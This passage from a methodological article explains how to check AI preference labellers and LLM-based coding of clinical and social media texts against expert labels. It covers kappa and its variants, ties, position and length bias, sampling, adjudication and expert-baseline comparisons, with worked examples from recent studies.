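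Pi measures the same thing, but it is also lower because the judge favoured the trained model 100% of the time and the clinicians did so 70% of the time. AC1 subtracts only the matches estimated to come from guessing, and it stays fairly close to the raw agreement because most labels favour one model.

These statistics aren't needed to tell whether training improved the model, because the clinicians preferred the trained model on 64 questions and the base model on 27. But Beikzadeh and colleagues also conclude that the judge can serve as a "scalable proxy for expert judgment". The zero is the important result for that purpose, because a rule that always chose the trained model would have matched the clinicians exactly as often as the judge did.

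A kappa near 0 was almost unavoidable with this sample. The team selected the 100 questions to reproduce the judge's results on the full test set, where the trained model won nearly every overall comparison, and a labeller who always gives the same label gets a kappa of 0. The judge, GPT-5, had also supplied the preferences used to train the model, which may be why it favoured that model so consistently.

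Safety was a much better test because the judge's labels were split about 54 to 46. If the split was similar on the untied questions, the source-coded kappa was between 0.38 and 0.47 (arithmetic). The judge therefore did distinguish between questions on safety, although it trailed individual clinicians. It seemed to beat them on overall preference, but that result gives no evidence that it distinguished between questions.

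The clinicians validated the judge's evaluation verdicts but did not check the preference labels used for training. To make those labels, GPT-5 played the 100 training personas and ranked five replies from the base model to each of 2,379 other questions. The best and worst replies to each question formed a training pair. The 70.3% figure may not carry over to these pairs, in which both replies come from the same model.

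Coding by source can also reveal favouritism that coding by position hides, since random ordering splits a favoured model's responses evenly between first and second place. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models at a rate 12 percentage points higher than humans did. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared judges from four families of open-weight models. Each family's responses got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. A developer can check for such favouritism by comparing how often the experts and the AI labeller choose each source.

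### What to do with ties

Experts often call two responses equal when they are allowed to. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs of answers as equally good. They agreed with the AI judge's ranking on 41 of the other 57 pairs (71.9%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). Calculated from these counts, agreement is 42.7% if ties count as mismatches and 63.0% if each tie counts as half a match. Anyone who publishes one of these figures should also publish the number of ties.

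Dropping ties limits the claim of agreement to pairs on which the experts saw a difference. An AI labeller that never ties still picks a winner for the other pairs. Unless the developer removes those labels, they go into training without an expert standard to support them.

Keeping ties as a third label changes the formula for expected agreement. If the labellers tie on shares $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the pairs, and at least one of them divides the rest evenly between first and second, then

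$$p_e = t_1 t_2 + \frac{(1-t_1)(1-t_2)}{2}$$

Suppose the experts tie on 20% of pairs and the AI labeller never does. Even if it matches the experts on every other pair, raw agreement is 0.80 and expected agreement is 0.40, so kappa cannot exceed 0.67. A low kappa may therefore be partly due to instructions that don't allow the AI labeller to declare ties.

Frequent ties can also inflate raw agreement, as any dominant label does. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used kappa to guard against this in *LLMAdBench*. The two responses in each of their pairs differ only in the advertisement's position, so they treated indifference as a meaningful response. The average pairwise kappa among their eight AI judges was 0.40 when the advertisement carried a sponsorship label and 0.38 when it did not.

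The treatment of ties and close calls can change measured agreement considerably. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had two people label each of 720 pairs, and 20% of the labels were "no preference". The annotators gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, but agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer. Weighted kappa, which treats opposite preferences as worse than a preference against a tie, was 0.40. It rose to 0.64 when the researchers excluded pairs on which the annotators' ratings were far apart. But removing the largest disagreements necessarily increases agreement, so 0.64 doesn't measure how well people agree on this task.

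### Position bias

An AI labeller's verdict can depend on the order of the responses. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses the term "position flip" for a pair on which the labeller prefers a different response after the two swap places. One of the two verdicts on such a pair matches the expert's preference and the other doesn't, so reversing the order doesn't necessarily make the labeller less accurate overall.

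Position bias does lower kappa, though. Suppose an AI labeller goes by position alone on a share $f$ of the pairs and agrees with the experts at rate $c$ on the rest. With random order, half of the position-driven labels match by luck. Raw agreement is $(1-f)c + f/2$, and so

$$\kappa = (1-f)(2c-1)$$

If $f$ is 0.25 and $c$ is 0.90, raw agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.60. Without the bias, kappa would be 0.80. An unbiased labeller that agrees with the experts on 80% of all pairs would also have a kappa of 0.60, so the developer has to run the pairs in both orders to tell the two labellers apart.

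Recently measured flip rates vary widely. Ai and colleagues tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the most stable one changed its answer on 24% of comparisons, while the average was 31%. Their pairs are unusually close, which probably raises the rate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and on 76% for Llama 3 8B. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, reports that its model flipped on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another.

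Swapping the order reveals order effects that repeating the same request would miss. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* gave the same winner in 98.6% of repeated requests, so nearly all of its flips came from the order. A balanced count of first and second choices doesn't rule out order effects either. In the second of the two studies, the model had almost no preference for either position on average, but its flip rate was practically the same as in the first.

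The direction of the bias can also change between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. On SummEval, a collection of summaries used in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model favoured the second response in 91% of the cases where it chose the same position in both orders. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 99.9%. Reusing a correction for first-response bias from one dataset on another could therefore make the labels worse.

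Random inconsistency can't explain very high flip rates. Awuni and colleagues show that if a judge has a stable preference and independently picks the preferred response with probability $p$ each time, the chance of a flip is $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%. If a judge ignores content and picks the first response with probability $q$, the chance is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is never below 50%. Their Gemma judge flipped on 78.8% of pairs, a rate that a judge ignoring content would reach by choosing the first response about 88% of the time. The rates of 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen could come from random inconsistency or from favoring one position.

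The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and either average the two results, as Lee and colleagues did, or record a tie when the preference reverses. The second method removes the effect of position but discards any real preference on those pairs. Awuni and colleagues lost a lot of preference data this way, since 55.4% of their judgements reversed.

The order in which experts see the two responses also matters. If the stronger model's response always comes first, an AI labeller that always answers "first" will look accurate. If the experts see each pair in the same order as the AI labeller, a shared habit of favouring the second response will raise agreement. Randomising the order separately for each expert prevents both problems.

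### Comparing an AI labeller with simple rules

Chance is a weak baseline. A position-coded kappa above zero shows that the AI labeller's choices are related to the experts' choices, but any superficial feature that experts tend to favour, most obviously length, could produce that result.

Suppose that experts prefer the longer response in 130 of 200 pairs. A rule that always picks the longer response, regardless of content, matches them 65% of the time, for a position-coded kappa of 0.30. Suppose also that an AI labeller picks the longer response in 160 pairs and matches the experts on 150, for a kappa of 0.50. It must then have matched them on 120 of the 130 pairs where they preferred the longer response, but on only 30 of the 70 where they preferred the shorter one, which is fewer than the 35 expected from random guessing.

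To measure the improvement over the rule, the developer can put the rule's agreement in place of expected agreement:

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.29$$

The AI labeller makes 29% fewer errors than the rule. A developer can also code each preference as "longer" or "shorter" and calculate kappa as usual, which gives 0.39. Under that coding, a labeller that always chose the longer response would get 0, just as the psychotherapy judge, which always chose the trained model, got 0 under coding by source. A developer can therefore choose the coding to match the rule that the AI labeller needs to beat.

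McNemar's test compares the AI labeller with the length rule using only the pairs on which they differ. In the example, they differ on 40 of the 200 pairs, so the comparison rests on those 40. The experts agree with the AI labeller on 30 of them and with the rule on 10, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. If the split were 22 to 18, a developer could not say that the AI labeller was better than the rule.

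Measured length bias also varies by judge and material. *DeepRepoQA* found a correlation of only 0.18 between answer length and the gap between AI and human scores, so length accounted for about 3% of the gap's variation. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found length bias in three of the four judges it analysed, but not in Skywork, and warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, every model built to explain the judge's choices included length as a baseline feature.

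Length bias was much more visible in academic advice taken from Reddit. Wedgwood and colleagues found that people there tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal ones. Across academic and legal advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preferences only about 30% of the time, a position-coded kappa of −0.40. Reversing every label would have given about 70% agreement. A result that far below chance could also come from a coding error that swaps the two responses, so it is worth checking for one before attributing the result to the judge.

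Experts may prefer a longer response because it covers something the shorter one leaves out, so a preference for longer responses isn't necessarily a mistake. The comparison only shows how much the AI labeller adds to the rule of always picking the longer response, which requires no model.

Other rules suit other datasets, and always giving the most common label is an easy one to include. Awuni and colleagues tested four judges, which matched the human consensus on 57.1% of 266 items, compared with 42.1% for that rule. For the advertising pairs, a natural rule is to prefer the response with the advertisement at the end. With one exception, every frontier judge ranked that placement highest, with or without a sponsorship label. Human readers ranked it highest only when there was a label, and otherwise preferred the advertisement late in the answer but not at the end.

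In *DeepSurvey*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced one member of a panel of human raters with an AI judge, and Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.658 to 0.640. When they replaced that person with random labels instead, it fell to 0.246. The AI judge was therefore much better than noise, but random labels are a far easier comparison than a rule based on length or formatting would have been.

A developer with enough human labels can also train a small model on some of them and compare the AI judge with it on the rest. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in this way. Before this training, it was less accurate than all eight frontier judges. Afterwards, with ties as a third option, it matched 50.5% of the human labels on advertisements with a sponsorship label and 55.8% on those without one, compared with 48.1% and 50.3% for the best frontier judge.

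## How automated coding of clinical and other texts is checked against experts

Coding a text means sorting it into categories, such as whether a patient's post mentions pain. Researchers now use language models to code hospital notes, social media posts and regulatory files, and they check the results against expert labels much as developers check preference labels. The procedure is more developed than it is for preference labels because content analysts and medical researchers had long checked human coders. Researchers start with a codebook that defines the categories, tune the model's prompt and then draw a separate test sample. At least two people label the sample without seeing the model's answers. Researchers settle any disagreements between these labelers and compare the model's labels with the final set.

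Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cancer Symptom Experiences and Related Psychosocial Concerns Through Chinese Social Media*, carried out most of this procedure. They collected 338,913 distinct posts from two Chinese platforms, Xiaohongshu and Zhihu, and used GPT-4o-mini to select those in which people described their own cancer, which left 26,086. The model then coded each of these posts for six symptoms and found at least one in 53.3%. Errors in either round of coding could change that percentage.

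### Writing the codebook

A codebook defines each category and sets rules for doubtful cases. In *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, Zhang, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe the one they are writing for the medical notes of US veterans with chronic pain. They began with a questionnaire on which patients rate their pain and how much it interferes with their enjoyment of life and general activity. "Enjoyment of life" is too abstract to look for in a doctor's note, so the team drew on established pain questionnaires to compile 101 more concrete descriptors. For instance, being able to walk only with crutches or a cane is evidence of interference with general activity. Following earlier research, they count a level of 7 or more out of 10 as severe.

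The codebook also has to allow for notes that don't contain an answer. The veterans' study, whose results are due in 2027, will report how often a note mentions pain but gives the experts too little information to judge its severity.

Gaps in a codebook can look like errors by the model. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details from pathology reports for a cancer registry. Its output matched the pathologists' reference labels about 92% of the time on average across fields, but only 16.4% of the time for distant metastasis. Chow and colleagues attribute the low figure to inconsistent conventions for recording that no evidence of spread had been found. For HER2, a protein that helps determine breast cancer treatment, the form had separate slots for a score, a percentage and a positive result, although only one of these had a clear clinical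 meaning. Accuracy for HER2 was 77.3%, compared with 98.7% for the oestrogen receptor. A clearer rule or a shorter form could fix these problems where a better model might not.

### Tuning the prompt on separate items

Researchers usually improve a prompt by reading the model's mistakes and rewriting the instructions. If they then measure accuracy on the same items, their estimate will tend to be too high, because some of the changes will have helped only with those items.

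Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, used different hospitals for development and testing. Venous thromboembolism is a blood clot in a vein, and hospitals estimate patients' risk of it with checklists called the Padua and Caprini scores. The team randomly divided 30 hospitals into two groups, taking 50 patients from 10 hospitals for development and 200 patients from the other 20 for the final test. Splitting by hospital makes for a harder test than splitting by patient, because doctors in the same hospital may share templates and habits of phrasing.

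Nineteen specialists reviewed the prompts over three rounds, adding definitions, rules and the phrases that doctors typically use for each item. On the test patients, replacing a basic prompt that gave only the task and the output format with the specialists' version raised mean kappa from 0.62 to 0.95 for the Padua items and from 0.66 to 0.88 for the Caprini items. The team had used the 50 development patients both to choose among six models and to refine the prompt. That is a small sample for both tasks, so they may not have found the best combination of model and prompt, but the separate test still gives a fair estimate for the combination they chose.

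Even a clean test covers only the kind of text it sampled. The model Chow and colleagues tested averaged 92.0% accuracy on reports from one Taiwanese hospital, but 77.5% on 242 reports from a multi-institution collection. Accuracy on the collection was 88.0% after they excluded 13 fields with known documentation problems, such as tests that older reports often left out. A registry planning to use the model on such reports would need both figures for the collection, because it would have to decide how to handle the missing fields.

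### Drawing the test sample

A simple random sample gives an unbiased estimate of overall agreement, but it may contain very few cases of a rare category. In the veterans' study, a preliminary model found severe interference with enjoyment of life in 88 of 6,747 notes. A random sample of 600 would include about eight of these. The team is therefore using the model's output to select 600 encounters, with at least 75 severe ones for each of the three questions.

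Sampling by the model's own label changes what the results mean, as the cancer study illustrates. Yu and colleagues drew 200 posts that the model had accepted and 200 that it had rejected, although it had rejected more than nine posts in ten. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Reference: person's own cancer account | Reference: other post |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 153 | 47 |
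| Model rejected | 24 | 176 |

Yu and colleagues report that the model accepted 153 of 177 genuine accounts (a sensitivity of 86.4%) and rejected 176 of 223 other posts (a specificity of 78.9%). Raw agreement was 82.2% and kappa was 0.645.

Those figures describe a collection in which the model accepts half the posts. In the real collection, it rejected 312,827 posts. If the 200 rejected posts in the sample represent all of them, about 12%, or roughly 37,500, were genuine accounts that the model missed, compared with about 20,000 that it found. Sensitivity would then be about 35%, specificity 98% and kappa 0.42.

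This calculation is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 12% runs from about 8% to 17%, which puts sensitivity between about 27% and 44%. The model also screened posts twice, first broadly and then more strictly, and the calculation would not hold if the rejected posts in the sample came only from those that passed the first screen. Either way, 86.4% is the sensitivity in an artificially balanced sample, and a reader could easily mistake it for the share of genuine accounts that the study captured.

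The model was correct on 76.5% of the posts it accepted and 88% of those it rejected. The researchers sampled each group separately, so these figures need no such adjustment. The 76.5% matters most for the rest of the study because it implies that about 6,100 of the 26,086 posts analysed were not people's accounts of their own cancer.

To estimate overall agreement from a sample like this, researchers weight each group by its size in the full dataset:

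$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of the dataset in group $h$, and $\hat p_h$ is the agreement in the sample from that group. For the cancer posts, this gives 0.077 × 0.765 + 0.923 × 0.88 = 0.87. Weighting raises overall agreement because most posts are easy to reject, even though kappa and sensitivity go down.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) used this kind of weighting in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. They used GPT-4.1 to extract details from public summaries of AI-based medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, such as whether the manufacturer had tested the device prospectively, on newly collected data. Prospective tests were uncommon, so the researchers used the model's labels to divide the summaries into three groups and sampled 78 summaries across the groups. For several other attributes, they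 weighted the results to match the full set of summaries. The model's agreement with the human annotators ranged from 70% on whether a device's intended use had changed to 89% on whether its hardware had changed.

### Labelling without seeing the model's answer

Yu and colleagues had two research assistants with backgrounds in oncology nursing label all 400 posts. Neither saw the model's decisions or the other assistant's. They agreed on 357 posts, with a kappa of 0.784. AC1 was almost the same, at 0.787, because the sample was balanced and they used each label about equally often.

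In the blood clot study, the physicians read the same processed text as the model and had no access to other records, so they could not use information about the patient that the model lacked. Because the record may be incomplete, the comparison tests only whether the model read it correctly.

When people compare two codes directly, they can be blinded to the source of each. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recode reports of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths that the manufacturers had already coded. Where the two codes differed, annotators chose the more suitable one without knowing which came from the model, and the researchers randomised the order. Leaving out ties, the annotators preferred the model's code 88% of the time for the type of event and 74% of the time for the device problem. These choices are effectively preference labels. They show how often annotators preferred the model's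 code when the two differed, not how often it was correct. The codes for the type of event differed in only 119 of 1,841 reports.

Showing annotators the model's draft can save a lot of work, but it may also anchor them to it. A tired pathologist might leave a doubtful entry alone instead of looking for the correct one. If two pathologists do this with the same draft, they will agree more with each other and the model will look more accurate, even if the entry is wrong.

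Chow and colleagues tested whether seeing the model's draft anchored pathologists' labels. Two pathologists had corrected the drafts for all 893 reports, reaching a kappa of 0.844 across 41 fields, and a third settled their disagreements. The same two labelled 196 of the reports without a draft. The researchers compared kappa with and without drafts in 93 cases, each covering one pathologist, one organ and one field. Kappa was unchanged in 72 cases, and the average difference was 0.015.

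That is fairly good evidence against a large anchoring effect in this setting, where many of the answers appear explicitly in the report, but it can't rule out a smaller one. The same people worked under both conditions, so they may have remembered some reports or picked up the draft's way of interpreting them. A stronger test would randomly assign pathologists to work with or without the draft. We also can't infer much from this result about open-ended judgements, where an annotator has less to check a draft against.

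### Settling disagreements

When two annotators disagree, a third person usually decides. This process, called adjudication, produces the reference labels that researchers compare with the model's labels. Researchers have to measure agreement between the annotators before adjudication, because afterward each item has only one label. The veterans' study, for example, will calculate Fleiss' kappa for its three experts before they discuss their differences.

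In the cancer study, a third researcher settled the 43 disputed posts. Adjudication was less independent in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026). A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist read 100 clinic notes and marked 17 kinds of symptom or sign, such as weakness and falls, as present or absent. They agreed on 1,535 of the 1,700 judgements. The neurologist then reviewed the other 165, keeping their own label in 93 cases and switching to the student's in 72. The 72 reversals suggest that the neurologist reconsidered the labels seriously, but people tend to find their own earlier reasoning persuasive. Hier and colleagues say an independent committee would have been preferable.

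GPT-5.2 differed from the resulting reference on 105 judgements. In 22 cases it left out a symptom that the reference included, and in 83 it reported one that the reference did not. The model had to quote supporting text for every symptom it reported, so Hier and colleagues could check them against the notes. They decided that 45 of the 83 apparent false positives were probably correct. The rest included symptoms that the note denied or described as resolved, and symptoms that the model had inferred from a medication.

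The reference contained a fair number of probable errors. Adjudication could not have caught all such errors, because it only resolves disagreements between annotators. If both annotators miss a mention of bladder trouble on the fourth page of a note, they agree that it is absent, so nobody checks again.

The 45 cases don't give a corrected accuracy figure for GPT-5.2. The reviewers looked only at the model's apparent false positives and could see its evidence for them, so the review could raise its score but not lower it. They had no comparable evidence for checking the symptoms it left out, and any symptom that both annotators and the model had missed would still count as a correct "absent". Hier and colleagues sensibly left their main results unchanged. A developer who wants to revise a reference should also recheck a random sample of items on which the annotators and the model agreed,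 ideally with reviewers who don't know the model's labels.

### Comparing the model with the reference

In the cancer study, the two people had a kappa of 0.784 with each other. The model had a kappa of 0.645 with the adjudicated labels, which both people helped to make. Because the model was compared with these joint labels rather than with one person, the difference between the two kappas does not measure the gap between human and machine performance.

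According to the published counts, the two raters agreed on 357 of the 400 posts. There were only two possible labels, so on each of the other 43 posts exactly one rater matched the adjudicated label. On average, each rater therefore matched it on 357 + 21.5 = 378.5 posts, or 94.6%. The model matched it on 82.2%.

That comparison favours the people, because their agreed answers became the reference. The multiple sclerosis study has the same imbalance. Against its reference, the student made 93 errors, the neurologist 72 and GPT-5.2 105. The two people could only be wrong on the 165 judgements they disagreed on, while the model could be wrong on any of the 1,700. Comparing the model with an expert who had no part in making the reference would be fairer.

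### Reporting errors by category

An average can hide a category that the model codes badly. Yu and colleagues had two people label another 300 posts for the six cancer symptoms and compared the model with each of them. Mean kappa was 0.714 with one rater and 0.754 with the other, but kappa varied widely across symptoms.

| Symptom | Kappa, model and first rater | Kappa, model and second rater |
|---|---|---|
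| Sleep disturbance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pain | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Fatigue | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Depression | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Anxiety | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Impaired physical function | 0.56 | 0.62 |

People who can't sleep usually say so, but a reader may have to infer impaired physical function from a remark about the stairs. The low values for physical function could therefore come from the model or from a category that people also find hard to apply. Comparing the two raters with each other would help distinguish these explanations, but the published table does not include that comparison.

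The choice of statistic can also hide poor agreement on a category. Ma and colleagues used prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa as a main measure because ordinary kappa can be very low for rare items. For a yes-or-no item, this adjusted kappa is $2p_o - 1$, the same as for preferences coded by position. The two position labels are about equally common, but most items on a medical checklist are absent from most records, so agreement on absences can keep the adjusted kappa high even when agreement on an item's presence is poor.

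One Caprini item records whether a medical patient is currently on bed rest, as 36 of the 200 test patients were. The model found 16 of them and flagged no one else. Raw agreement was 90% and the adjusted kappa was 0.80, but ordinary kappa was 0.57 and sensitivity was 44%. A hospital that relied on the model's coding of this item to find patients on bed rest would miss more than half of them. Ma and colleagues publish the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for every item, so readers can check for such misses. The counts also show that nine of the 38 Caprini items never occurred in the test patients, so the model's near-perfect agreement on those items is no evidence that it would recognise a real case.

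Small errors can add up when researchers combine codes into a score. Accuracy on individual Caprini items averaged 98%, but the model put only about 86% of patients in the correct risk group out of four. Its sensitivity for the low-risk group was 22%, which is consistent with correctly identifying two of nine patients. Researchers should therefore check the final score as well as its components.

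The check also has to cover every variable that a study reports. Yu and colleagues state that they did not compare the model's coding of cancer type, disease stage or coping strategies with human labels. Experts therefore did not check their finding that 27.2% of posts described a way of coping, although the same paper includes two fairly careful validations.

### How often healthcare studies report enough to judge

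Many studies don't report how well their human annotators agreed, so a reader cannot tell whether the annotators disagreed with each other as often as they disagreed with the model. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (Huang, Tse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies, 33 of which compared a model with human labels. Among the 26 that used more than one annotator, only nine reported agreement between annotators.

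Healthcare researchers also use language models to judge the quality of other models' answers, which is closer to preference labelling. A 2026 scoping analysis of these judges found raw agreement with humans ranging from 0.66 to 0.96. In one of the studies it covered, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. This gap is not alarming, because the two values imply an expected chance agreement of 0.51, about what two evenly used labels would produce. It is more worrying that one judge's agreement fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when the reference changed. A reported 83% agreement with experts is therefore incomplete without a description of which experts made the reference and how.

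### Search engines and social science

Search companies also had to choose a reference for labels of how relevant a page is to a query. They have traditionally paid trained workers to guess what the searcher wanted. In 2023, Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft described how they had instead developed a language model prompt to match feedback from real searchers, who knew what they had been looking for. They reported that the model was as accurate as human labellers, but that paraphrasing the prompt could change its accuracy. Preference datasets rarely have such a direct reference, because the people who judge the responses are usually not the ones who wrote the prompts.

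Social scientists began using language models for coding at around the same time. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli tested ChatGPT on tweets and news articles, using trained annotators' labels as the reference. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average. Its labels also matched across repeated runs more often than trained annotators' labels matched each other, though this measures consistency rather than correctness.

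Social scientists usually code texts to answer a broader question, such as whether one group talks about a topic more than another or whether a law changed how people write. In 2025, Joachim Baumann and colleagues tested whether such conclusions hold when a language model does the coding. They used 18 models to repeat 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported. About a third of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half with small models. The errors included missed effects, false effects and effects in the wrong direction.

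Better models made fewer of these errors, but high accuracy did not eliminate them. For example, suppose researchers collect 1,000 posts from each of two platforms, and 200 posts on each mention pain. The model makes no false positives, but it finds 180 of the mentions on one platform and only 140 on the other, perhaps because people there write more indirectly. Across all 2,000 posts, its accuracy is 96% and its kappa is 0.86, which most researchers would consider excellent. Yet the researchers would conclude that pain is mentioned more often on the first platform (18% against 14%, with a p-value of about 0.015), even though the true rate is 20% on both.

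Overall agreement can't reveal this problem, which arises when errors vary with the variable under study. Researchers who plan to compare groups need to measure errors within each group. For example, Yu and colleagues found that the frequency of individual symptoms differed between Xiaohongshu and Zhihu, but their validation tables show agreement by symptom and not by platform. Different error rates on the two platforms could account for part of the difference.

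Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings. It can happen by accident, but they found it is also very easy to do on purpose, because a researcher could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant by trying a few paraphrased prompts. Separating tuning items from test items doesn't prevent this if the researcher can still switch prompts after seeing the result, so the researcher needs to commit to a model and prompt before testing the hypothesis. Human labels also protected substantially against false findings, and statisticians have developed ways to combine them with model labels to correct an estimate.

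Developers who train on preference labels face a similar risk, because the trained model can learn whatever pattern the AI labeller's errors follow.

### Why coding is easier to validate than preferences

Suppose two annotators disagree about whether a clinic note reports a fall. If the codebook says whether a near-fall counts and how far back to look, a third reader can find the sentence about the patient slipping in the bathroom and show it to the annotator who missed it. That annotator will probably agree that the label was wrong. Hier and colleagues could question their own reference labels because the model had quoted passages that anyone could check.

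The two replies to the person who feared poisoning are much harder to adjudicate, because therapists who prefer different replies may not have overlooked anything. A third therapist can break the tie, but only by two to one, and another panel might vote the other way. In the psychotherapy study by Beikzadeh and colleagues, the clinicians agreed so little on overall preference that their majority label is much less informative than an adjudicated label about a fall.

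Some coding is difficult, as the figures for physical function show, and some features of a response are nearly as easy to check as a symptom in a note. Experts could record whether each reply recommends a clinical assessment, asks about immediate danger or gives incorrect medical information. A developer could validate those labels with a codebook and adjudication, then say with some confidence whether the AI labeller detects a missing safety question. The therapists might still disagree about how much a missing safety question should count against a warmer reply, and the overall preference label depends on that judgement.

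## Using experts' agreement with one another as the standard

To interpret an AI labeller's kappa with an expert, a developer needs the expert baseline, which is the experts' agreement with one another on the same items. A kappa of 0.50 may be poor or very good. If two experts who label the same pairs reach 0.85 with each other, a labeller at 0.50 makes many mistakes that experts don't. If they reach only 0.45, the labeller agrees with an expert about as closely as a second expert would.

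*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives an example, although its four annotators were not necessarily experts. They scored 168 images with the help of a reference explanation, and the average weighted kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.531. An AI judge's kappa with each annotator was between 0.532 and 0.581. The judge therefore agreed with each annotator at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another on average, even though its kappa values would look mediocre on their own.

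### A simple model of expert error

Suppose that every preference pair has a true label and that the two labels are equally common. Each expert gives the true label with probability $q$, the AI labeller gives it with probability $r$, and they all make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is 0.5, so their kappa is

$$\kappa_{EE} = 2\big[q^2 + (1-q)^2\big] - 1 = (2q-1)^2$$

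The same steps give the kappa between the labeller and an expert:

$$\kappa_{LE} = (2q-1)(2r-1)$$

A labeller's kappa with an expert can be higher than the kappa between two experts. If experts are right on 85% of pairs and the labeller is right on 90%, two experts agree on 74.5% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.49, and the labeller agrees with an expert on 78%, for a kappa of 0.56. The second kappa is higher because the labeller makes fewer mistakes than a second expert would. A perfect labeller would still reach only 0.70, because the expert is wrong on 15% of pairs. In this model, the highest possible kappa with an expert is the square root of the kappa between two experts.

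A majority vote removes some individual error, so a labeller can agree more with the majority than two experts agree with each other. With the same numbers, the majority of three experts is right on 93.9% of pairs, and the labeller's kappa with that majority is 0.70. A labeller only as accurate as one expert would reach 0.61, compared with 0.49 between two experts. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, the judge's kappa with the annotators' majority was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two annotators. That is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason, and the judge's kappas with each annotator are the fairer comparison.

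Simulations of agreement statistics often use the same kind of model. In one scenario from *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), each simulated annotator independently flips 10% of the true yes-or-no labels. The paper calls this high agreement, but if both labels were equally common, kappa would be only 0.64, below Krippendorff's lower threshold.

### When experts share their mistakes

The model fails if experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every expert chooses the worse reply on 10% of pairs because of a confidently stated but outdated medical claim. On the other 90%, each expert is right nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are independent. The table compares two AI labellers that are also right nine times out of ten on those other pairs.

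| | Right on | Kappa with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 81% of pairs | 0.68 |
| AI labeller fooled by the same claims | 81% of pairs | 0.68 |
| AI labeller that recognises the outdated claims | 91% of pairs | 0.48 |

The more accurate labeller has the lower kappa because it disagrees with the experts on every pair they got wrong. Under the simple model, an expert baseline of 0.68 would also imply that each expert is right on 91% of pairs, which is 10 points too high.

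Adding more experts of the same kind would not reveal the problem, since they would believe the same claims. The developer would need other evidence, such as a check of the medical claims against current guidelines. Most preference datasets have no such evidence for the overall preference label, so when a labeller scores below the expert baseline, the developer can't tell whether it is worse than the experts or detected something they missed.

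### Leaving one expert out

Researchers usually test whether an AI labeller could replace an expert by comparing both with the same group of other experts. They set aside one expert's labels, measure how well that expert and the AI labeller each agree with the remaining experts, and repeat this for every expert.

The judge and the expert it is compared with have to be measured against the same other experts. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* reports a correlation of 0.698 between the judge's scores and the mean of all four annotators, while each annotator's correlation with the mean of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. A mean of four people contains less individual error than a mean of three, so this comparison slightly favours the judge.

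A small difference could also be due to chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, so it can't be used on the counselling dataset, which has only two therapists.

1. Set aside expert $j$. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label as the AI labeller, and the share who gave the same label as expert $j$.
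2. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the proportion of items on which the labeller's share is at least as high as expert $j$'s. Let $\rho^h_j$ be the proportion on which expert $j$'s share is at least as high as the labeller's. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance in the labeller's favour. With fewer than 30 items, use a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution.
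4. Repeat for every expert, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of experts for whom the labeller won the test. A winning rate of at least 0.5 is a pass.

The correction in step 4 is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. It allows for tests that depend on each other, as these do because each expert's labels are used to judge the others. With three experts, the labeller needs at least two wins. It gets three if the largest p-value is at most 0.027, and otherwise gets two if two of the p-values are at most 0.018.

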